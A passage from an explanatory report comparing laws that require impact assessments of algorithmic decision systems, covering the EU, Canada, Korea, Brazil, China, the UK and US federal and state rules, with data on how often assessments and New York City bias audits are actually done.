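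Because the DPIA comes first, it makes sense for the office to write it now and add to it later for the FRIA. The office can reuse the DPIA's description of the system, its analysis of risks to applicants and many of its safeguards. It would still have to add whatever the DPIA leaves out, such as how often the office will use the software and which people are affected without having given any data.

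Copying the relevant parts of the DPIA into the FRIA is safer than referring to them, although Article 27 allows both. The market surveillance authority may not have the DPIA, and its officials may not take the time to request it.

### Canada's directive

In Canada, only about 97 federal institutions must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The duty applies to any system that helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. For those institutions, it is broader than the EU's duty because it isn't limited to a list of risky subjects and the system need not involve AI.

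A department therefore needs an assessment even if the software only summarises a file for the officer who decides, or gathers information from several databases. The rules cover a chatbot that suggests a course of action to officers, but not one that points the public to government websites. They also exclude programs that apply a rule requiring no judgement, such as a legal minimum age of 18. Pilots count if their results affect real clients, but laboratory tests don't. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rules to decisions about the government's own staff, including hiring, performance management and security screening.

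Most gaps in the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* depend on who is using the system. The Canada Revenue Agency, which makes a great many decisions about individuals, is excluded by the law that created it. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the armed forces. It also excludes bodies that report to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. National security systems are exempt, but under the scope guide, departments should still follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. The directive does not bind provinces or cities.

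The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for completing the assessment and publishing the final result before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the result goes on the government's open data portal in English and French. Anyone can read it there, but the EU doesn't offer this public access for either of its assessments. If a department licenses proprietary software, the directive requires the department to preserve the government's right to inspect and test it for purposes such as audits, investigations or court cases. A city could copy that clause when negotiating with a secretive vendor.

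The directive originally applied to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that departments significantly modified. The government strengthened the rules on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* page describes the changes as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. According to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, published by a digital services firm, systems from before that date had to comply by 24 June 2026. Even before the 2025 changes, departments needed an assessment for anything developed or bought since April 2020, so a department that did its first one in June 2026 may have been years late.

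The government enforces the directive internally. The Treasury Board can take any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows against an institution, but the directive sets no fines and gives applicants no new right to sue. A department can also ask an internal review board for an exception. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance and send it to the Secretariat before launch, which would at least stop a department from claiming that it had overlooked the rule.

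The Canadian government proposed a separate law for companies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, but the bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The act would have required whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, with fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue. A bank in Toronto therefore has no federal duty to do an algorithmic impact assessment before using a credit model, though privacy and human rights law still apply. Quebec is stricter. Since September 2023, its companies and public bodies have had to do a privacy impact assessment before acquiring, developing or overhauling a system that uses personal information.

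### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including health care, hiring, lending and decisions about public services. A company that offers a product or service using such a system must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records.

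The same law requires only that the company "endeavour" to assess the impact on people's basic rights in advance, and there is no fine for skipping the assessment. The government can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to correct other violations, but it has promised a grace period of at least a year.

However, companies do have a commercial incentive to assess their products. Korean state bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have had an impact assessment. A housing office, for example, could ask each bidder for its assessment and prefer those that had one. This incentive could work well in markets where the state is a big customer, but it is much weaker for a company that sells hiring software to private firms.

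Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would go further than the Korean law. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to do an algorithmic impact assessment, divide the work according to their roles, and publish the conclusions without revealing trade secrets. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation, or 2% of a company group's revenue in Brazil. The private employer with the CV screener would have to take part in the assessment, although the EU's FRIA requirement does not apply to it. For now, Brazil's data protection law allows the data protection authority to demand an impact report on an organisation's use of personal data.

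### China's two sets of duties

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation to do an impact assessment before it uses personal data for automated decisions, handles sensitive data, or sends personal data abroad. The organisation has to consider whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how people could be affected, and whether the safeguards match the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years but doesn't have to publish it. In serious cases, fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

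This duty resembles the EU's DPIA requirement and would cover all four of the earlier examples. It is broader in that any automated decision-making with personal data triggers it, whether or not the risk is high.

The second set of duties applies to online services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company that uses a recommendation algorithm in such a service must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the company's own assessment of the algorithm, and part of the information becomes public. Generative AI services of this kind also need a security assessment under rules that took effect in August 2023.

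These filings protect the state's interests at least as much as those of individuals. A national technical standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. A video app with a hundred million users would have to file, but the housing office probably would not, because its rankings decide who gets a flat and don't spread opinions.

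### The Council of Europe convention and the United Kingdom

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. Each must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use.

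These duties fall on governments, so a housing office could not break the convention, but its government could if it had no adequate rules for public bodies. For private companies, a government can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other means, which leaves a lot of room for weak rules. The convention does not cover national security. States report to one another on what they have done, and nobody can fine them. The Council's HUDERIA method, with its four ratings for each harm, is optional guidance on assessing and managing risks.

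The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on existing laws. Its version of the GDPR still requires a DPIA in much the same cases as the EU's, but its rules on automated decisions have diverged. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* reports that a new law replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to let software make important decisions alone, provided they tell people, let them contest the result and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. Government policy also requires central government departments to publish records of their more important algorithmic tools, but it does not bind city councils.

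The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination in whatever they do. In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this duty in a case Edward Bridges brought against South Wales Police, which had scanned the faces of crowds with live facial recognition. The judges found that the force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

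The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of its training data. The court thought this was understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, because a public body can't hand its equality duty to a supplier. A British housing office whose vendor refused to explain the blank income box would be in the same position and would have to test the software itself or buy something else.

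## What the law requires in the United States

No general federal law requires an American company to assess an AI system before using it on people. Federal law does forbid discrimination in housing, credit and employment, whether a person or a program makes the decision. But a landlord can comply with the Fair Housing Act without writing down what its software might do to applicants. A White House memorandum requires federal agencies to do assessments, and state privacy laws require some companies to do them. Colorado passed a broader requirement for companies in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect.

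### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Members of Congress have been trying to create a general duty to conduct impact assessments since 2019, when Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act. They introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The latest Senate version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to require impact assessments of automated decision systems and of "augmented critical decision processes", meaning the whole procedure in which a company uses such a system to make an important decision, such as who gets a home, a job or a loan. A landlord using the housing office's software would therefore have to examine how its clerks use the ranking as well as the ranking itself.

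The company would compare the new process with the one it replaces, consult people who are affected, test how well the system works for different groups, and try to reduce any serious harm it found. It would also send summary reports to the FTC. PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, a summary of the House version, describes a searchable public repository of these systems that would also show people how to contest a decision. The requirements would apply to larger companies, such as those with average annual receipts of $50 million. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the House bill would also give the FTC a new Bureau of Technology, let state attorneys general sue, and leave state laws in place.

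Neither bill has left committee. LegiScan's *US HB5511* (2025) lists 31 sponsors for the House version, all Democrats, in a Congress that Republicans control. Both bills will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Party control only partly explains the lack of progress, because the 2022 version also stayed in committee when Democrats held both chambers.

Congress came closest with a different bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which would have required large holders of personal data to assess their algorithms. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, with support from both parties. It never reached a vote of the full House, partly because Californian politicians objected that it would override their state's privacy law.

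Clarke has since introduced a stricter bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require evaluations before deployment and impact assessments afterwards, and would also ban discrimination by algorithms.

### Federal agencies and memorandum M-25-21

The federal government does require its own agencies to assess their AI systems. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It replaced a stricter memorandum from the Biden administration but kept the requirement for impact assessments.

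The duty applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to housing, credit, work and government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, though an agency can document why a particular system is not.

The "principal basis" test is narrower than the Canadian rule, which covers software that only summarises a file for the person who decides. If a federal agency ran the housing ranking, it might argue that its clerks make the decisions about the top 50 households. That argument would be hard to make for the other 8,950 because nobody reads their files.

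An assessment under M-25-21 must cover:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit;
- whether the data and the model are good enough for that purpose;
- the possible effects on the public, including on privacy and civil rights;
- when and how the agency will reassess the system;
- the costs;
- the results of a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system;
- a decision by a responsible official to accept the remaining risk.

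The agency must also test the system before deployment, monitor it, train the people who operate it, maintain human oversight, offer appeals and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place for high-impact systems. After that date, they must stop using a system that does not comply, unless they have a waiver. The rules exempt small, time-limited pilots under certain conditions and do not cover national security systems.

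An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must track each waiver and report it to OMB. M-25-21 also makes chief AI officers responsible for speeding up their agencies' use of AI. This is a weakness, because the official who can waive an assessment is under pressure to get systems running. An independent reviewer inside the agency provides some check but can't overrule the officer.

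Agencies list their AI systems in public inventories. On the 2025 template, they report whether each high-impact system has had an impact assessment, testing and an independent review. Agencies compiled these answers before the April deadline, so a "no" shows that the work was unfinished but doesn't prove a breach.

The memorandum does not bind cities, states or private companies, even those that receive federal money. It also does not give applicants a right to sue if an agency skips the assessment. A later administration can withdraw it, just as the current administration replaced the previous memorandum.

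### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado went much further in May 2024. As signed, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone, such as one on housing, employment, lending or health care.

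The act required deployers to run a risk management programme throughout the life of the system. The programme had to be reasonable when compared with NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, allowing for the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment for each system and repeat it at least once a year and within 90 days of a major modification.

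The assessment had to state the system's purpose, uses and benefits. It had to analyse any foreseeable risk of discrimination and describe the steps taken against it. It also covered the input data, the output, any data used to customise the system, the performance measures and known limitations, what people were told, and the monitoring after launch. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment has similar contents, but discrimination was the only harm this assessment had to analyse, so it could have left out a fault that hurt every group equally.

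The public would not have seen most of these assessments. The attorney general could demand them, but the act exempted them from the state's open records law. The act did require deployers to describe on their websites how they managed the risk of discrimination, and to tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had discriminated.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment, the risk programme and the website statement if they used the system as intended and did not train it on their own data. In return, they had to show consumers any comparable assessment the developer had given them. Consumers dealing with a small landlord might therefore have seen an assessment that those dealing with a large one could not.

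Colorado's act also gave companies a legal incentive to do this work well. According to the official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), a court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it followed the act's requirements. A company also had a defence if it complied with a recognised risk framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations.

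Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Lawmakers could not agree on how to improve it, so in 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A working group then proposed a replacement that, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, focused on transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights.

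Senators introduced the new bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and it passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the bill and the 2024 act, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive".

### What Colorado dropped and what replaced it

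Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as enacted, repeals the state's 2024 AI provisions and replaces them with new ones. Its main duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act (duties never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | Dropped |
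| Impact assessment | Required, at least once a year | Dropped |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| What developers give deployers | Documents needed for an impact assessment, including on bias | Intended and harmful uses, training data categories, limitations, instructions, and notice of material updates |
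| Notice to the person | Before the decision | Before the system is used; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | The principal reasons, and how the system contributed | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and of the system's role |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

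The new act applies when a system "materially influences" a decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. ZwillGen, a law firm, considers this somewhat narrower than the old test, which required only that the output could have changed the outcome.

The act would clearly cover a private landlord in Denver that used the housing software to rank people on its waiting list. It also covers decisions about public benefits, but it places its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", and its definitions don't settle whether a city housing office is one.

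Some of the replacements are improvements. One requires developers to tell each deployer within a reasonable time about a material update, including a change to default settings that is likely to affect the system's output. The update that switched the housing software's city average back on would count as a material update.

The standard for human review is also more demanding than most. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output".

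But the applicant's new rights would help with some harms much more than others. The man who is paid in cash could ask the landlord to correct the average income that the software put in his blank box, because that figure is factually wrong. The woman sleeping at her sister's flat could not use this right, because all her data is accurate and the act excludes predictions and scores from correction. She could ask for a human review, but she would first have to suspect a problem, and the act no longer entitles her to the principal reasons for the decision.

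The act is also hard to apply to a waiting list. The landlord must send its explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, but the software re-ranks everyone each night and never formally refuses anyone. The landlord could argue that most people on the list have not had a decision.

Even when the rights work, they help only one person at a time. Suppose the software scores people who stay with relatives too low, 100 applicants lose out as a result, and three of them ask for a review. A careful reviewer could move all three up the list without noticing what they have in common, and the other 97 would stay where they were. An impact assessment is a way to look for that pattern before anyone loses a flat, and nothing in the new act serves the same purpose.

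The act does put some pressure on companies through discrimination lawsuits. It requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's responsibility, and it voids contract terms that would shield either company from paying for its own discriminatory acts. A vendor facing that liability has good reason to test its product, even if no law requires a written assessment. However, the applicant has to discover the discrimination and prove it under existing law.

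Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of an employee, or two days of staff time a week. With so little time to cover the whole state, the office will probably depend on complaints to learn of violations.

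Several industries have their own exemptions. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and the law applies to most health care providers only when they make employment decisions.

### The attorney general's rules and xAI's lawsuit

Much of this depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The office published a draft on 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, reports that the draft set detailed standards for when AI materially influences a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. The draft also extended duties to "midstream" developers. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a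 public hearing on 26 October.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this wouldn't bind the office later. The objection is fair, and a company that sees the final rules in late December can't redesign its review process by January 1. A full year is harder to justify, since the main duties have been in the statute since May. Consumer groups, including EPIC, pressed for stronger rules at the same hearing.

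On 9 April 2026, before the new act existed, xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the complaint alleged that the law would make developers give up objective truth-seeking to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also claimed the law was unconstitutionally vague, burdened commerce between states and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

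The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the law violated equal protection both by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state to pause enforcement (HR Dive, 2026). The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction, counting from "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. This can mean that the 28 days began when Polis signed the new act, and so ended in June, or that they begin only when the attorney general adopts final rules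 for it. In October, Mills described the case as continuing and enforcement as still suspended.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could still delay the new law. xAI would need somewhat different arguments, because the equal protection claims were about the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which SB 26-189 omits. A company could still object to the notices and explanations as compelled speech, but governments have long required lenders to explain refusals of credit.

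### California's risk assessments

California's privacy regulations impose the country's most detailed assessment duty on private companies. The state's privacy regulator adopted them in 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply only to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, which are those that meet any one of three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives these as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. A landlord with 1,000 flats at $2,000 a month takes in $24 million a year and would probably be exempt, but one with 1,200 flats would not. The act does not cover a city housing office.

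A covered business must do a risk assessment before it starts any of these:

- selling personal information, or sharing it for targeted advertising;
- processing sensitive personal information, with some exceptions for employers;
- using automated decision-making technology for a "significant decision" about finances, housing, education, employment or health care;
- inferring traits such as ability, reliability or health by systematically observing job applicants, workers or students, or from someone's presence in a sensitive place such as a clinic;
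- using personal information to train certain systems, including those for significant decisions and for recognising faces or emotions.

The assessment must state a specific purpose; "to improve our services" is too vague. It lists the information involved, how long the business keeps it, how many people it concerns and who else receives it. For an automated decision, the business must explain the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. The assessment also sets out the benefits, the possible harms to people's privacy and the safeguards, and records whether the business will go ahead with the processing. Someone with a say in that decision must review and approve the document. The regulations' stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, which goes further than most assessment laws.

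The definition of automated decision-making seriously limits this trigger for an assessment. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a system counts only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. It does not count if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid this trigger by giving a person real control, which may well protect applicants. But it can also simply claim to have done so, and without an assessment the regulator has no document to check. Other triggers may still apply, for example if the landlord's form asks about health.

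Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities they started before 2026 and still continue. They must assess new activities before starting them. They must review every assessment at least once every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Separate duties on automated decisions, such as giving notice and letting people opt out or appeal, start on 1 January 2027.

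By 1 April 2028, a business must tell the state how many assessments it did in 2026 and 2027, for which kinds of activity and with which categories of information. An executive must vouch for the report under penalty of perjury, which at least makes it risky to report an assessment that nobody did. The business has to hand over the full assessments only if the regulator or the attorney general asks for them, and it then has 30 days to do so.

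### Assessments under other states' privacy laws

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and most of them require a "data protection assessment" for risky uses of personal data. Virginia's law, in force since 2023, was the first to do so, and many of the others copy its list of risky uses: targeted advertising, selling data, sensitive data, and profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, financial or physical injury, or similar harm. The company weighs the benefits against the risks to consumers, taking safeguards into account. The attorney general can demand the document, but the public can't. The Utah and Iowa privacy laws don't require an assessment.

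Colorado's privacy law includes this requirement too, and SB 26-189 did not repeal it. So some companies in Colorado must still assess software that profiles people, even though the AI-specific assessment is gone.

These laws do not cover many of the most important decisions. They exempt government bodies, and nearly all exclude people acting as employees or job applicants, so outside California, software that screens CVs usually needs no assessment, though New York City separately requires bias audits of some hiring software. Many also exempt banks. Virginia and Colorado use a threshold of 100,000 people, so a landlord with 9,000 applicants would normally fall below it.

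Connecticut went further in 2025, when it amended its privacy law to require an impact assessment for profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The requirement applies to activities that begin from August 2026. The required contents closely follow those of the assessment that Colorado included in its 2024 act and later abandoned. They range from purpose and benefits to monitoring after launch, but cover harm to consumers in general, not only discrimination. Connecticut also lowered the law's threshold to 35,000 people and removed it for most companies that handle sensitive data.

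### Legal protection for following NIST's framework

A state can also encourage risk management by giving companies that do it a legal defence. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires no impact assessment, but it bans some uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. Testing and user feedback can also support the defence.

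This protection has limited practical value. Under the Texas act, a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent, so a landlord whose software ranked workers paid in cash too low would probably not need a defence. Substantial compliance is also hard to judge when a framework, like NIST's, lets each company choose which parts to apply.

In Montana, anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's AI framework or a comparable standard. Tennessee's privacy law offers a defence to companies with a written privacy programme based on NIST's privacy framework, which is separate from its AI framework. Colorado's 2024 act included a defence for following an AI framework, but that defence ended along with the act.

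### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and the Trump administration wants it to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to curb state AI laws by other means. He told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones, and the order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

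An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can stop a state from enforcing one, so a company that ignored California's regulations because of the order would still be breaking the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the intervention in xAI's case as consistent with the order and with a legislative framework that the administration published in March 2026. In July, the administration made a further proposal against state AI laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed.

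As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules, so California's risk assessments, the other privacy laws, and the state laws on the most capable models (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) still stand. The bill that the order asked officials to draft would let states keep regulating some subjects, including child safety and their own purchase and use of AI. If Congress passed such a bill, a state could still require assessments from its own housing agency but perhaps not from a private landlord using the same software.

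Federal pressure may have helped end Colorado's assessments, but it is hard to say how much. The working group's proposal and the final bill both came after the December order. Yet the governor had asked for major changes in 2024, before this administration took office, and lawmakers had postponed the act in August 2025. The working group published its proposal weeks before xAI sued. Colorado's politicians had been trying to change or delay the act for two years, and the lawsuit mostly made that more urgent.

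## Whether assessments get done and what they change

An organisation that is required to do an assessment can skip it, do it badly, or do it well and then carry on as planned. Researchers can check compliance by counting the assessments done and comparing the total with the number due. To judge quality, they have to read the assessments and ideally check them against what happened later. The effect on harm is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the organisation would have done without the assessment. Researchers have counted assessments fairly often, read them less often, and almost never measured their effect on harm.

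### Counting Canada's assessments

Canadian federal departments must publish each assessment before the system goes live. When the rule was still new, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board, which had issued the rule. The Department of National Defence had reportedly skipped an assessment.

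By April 2024, four years after the rule became binding on departments, they had published 18 assessments, according to researchers writing in The Conversation. World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reported 22 that August. Departments have published more since then. One from March 2026, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), covers an assistant for staff who handle pay cases.

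When Kaye interviewed the officials in charge, nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. If that was about ten of the 22, the other 96 or so institutions under the directive had published a dozen between them. Some of those institutions may have no system that requires an assessment. This seems unlikely for nearly all of them, but the number of published assessments isn't enough to tell.

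The article in The Conversation compared its 18 assessments with 303 uses of AI in the Canadian government that its researchers had listed in their own register. That is 6%, which shows how little the public could learn about most of these systems. It isn't a compliance rate, because nobody had established how many of the 303 uses needed an assessment.

### Why 409 is the wrong number to divide by

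In November 2025, the government published its own register, which lists 409 AI systems at 42 institutions. The figures of 22 and 409 are fifteen months apart and measure different things, so the low ratio between them, about 5%, could be misleading.

The register covers AI used for any purpose, while the directive covers only software that helps to make administrative decisions about people. A program that transcribes meetings therefore belongs in the register but needs no assessment. The register also includes early-stage projects and, according to the Government of Canada, systems that "are or have been in use", so some may have gone out of use before an assessment was required. Others may be exempt because of their age, their national security purpose or the institution that runs them. A scoring system built from hand-written rules can also need an assessment even though it isn't AI,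 in which case it might not appear among the 409 in the register.

The Government of Canada assembled the register from existing sources, including answers to parliamentary questions, access to information requests and published assessments. A compliance rate calculated from the register would probably be too high, because a system with an assessment was likely to be included, while one whose department had skipped the assessment and told nobody about it could be left out.

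*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that institutions use 86% of the systems internally, for efficiency. The number that needed an assessment could be higher than the remaining 57 or so, because internal systems can affect the public too. Only clerks would use the imaginary housing office's ranking software, but it would still determine who waited another year for a flat. The directive also covers decisions about the government's own staff, so even a purely internal hiring tool may need an assessment.

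The number of assessments departments owed could be 50 or 200. If it was 50 in August 2024, they had published up to 44% of them, and if it was 200, no more than 11%. Finding out would require checking the systems one at a time, and the register gives too little detail to do this for many of them.

This lack of detail is the main subject of the study. The lead researcher sorted the descriptions according to what they covered: the algorithm, the procedures around it or the judgement left to staff. The other three researchers then discussed and refined the categories. The team did not calculate how often two people would have sorted an entry the same way. Das and colleagues found plenty of information about what the software could do, but very little about how much discretion officials keep, what training they get or how they handle uncertain results. Staff may get training that a short entry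 doesn't mention, but a reader can't tell whether a person is making the decision, which is one of the things that determine whether the directive's stricter requirements have been met.

Adding a column on impact assessments to Canada's AI register would help a great deal. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa suggested linking each entry to its assessment or, if the document isn't public, at least indicating whether the department did one. The column could also explain why an assessment wasn't necessary. It would be easy to add, since the government describes the current register as an early version and is collecting comments on it.

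Even a full count of assessments would not show whether they are up to date. The Treasury Board of Canada requires departments to review them on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change, but a count would include an assessment from 2021 even if the software had changed greatly since then.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the same problem with a different kind of rule, Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among candidates. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

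The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If the tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing for discrimination could use that ratio as evidence.

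Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit, but the other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, or not for jobs in the city. Others may have used it and concluded that the law didn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read CVs can decide that its software meets none of these conditions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes employers' discretion over whether they are in scope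 as the law's main weakness. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that honestly decided it was out of scope from one that ignored the law.

The possible compliance rates again vary widely. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. If the law covered that share of the 391 employers, about 5% of the covered employers had complied. If it covered only 40 employers, the rate was 45%.

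The city could find out, since its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can ask employers what software they use. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller's office published a review of how the department had enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors called them potential because they faced some of the same uncertainty as the students, but the difference still suggests that the department had not checked the companies very carefully.

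The review also found that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. This is weak evidence of how many employers comply. Applicants who get no notice have the best grounds for complaint, but they are the least likely to complain because they have no reason to think that software was involved.

The city could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring every large employer to post a statement, even if it was only "we use no such tool" or "our tool is not covered because recruiters also score each CV". Most employers could write that in ten minutes. Posting a false statement would be much riskier for an employer than posting nothing.

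### A vendor whose average looked fine

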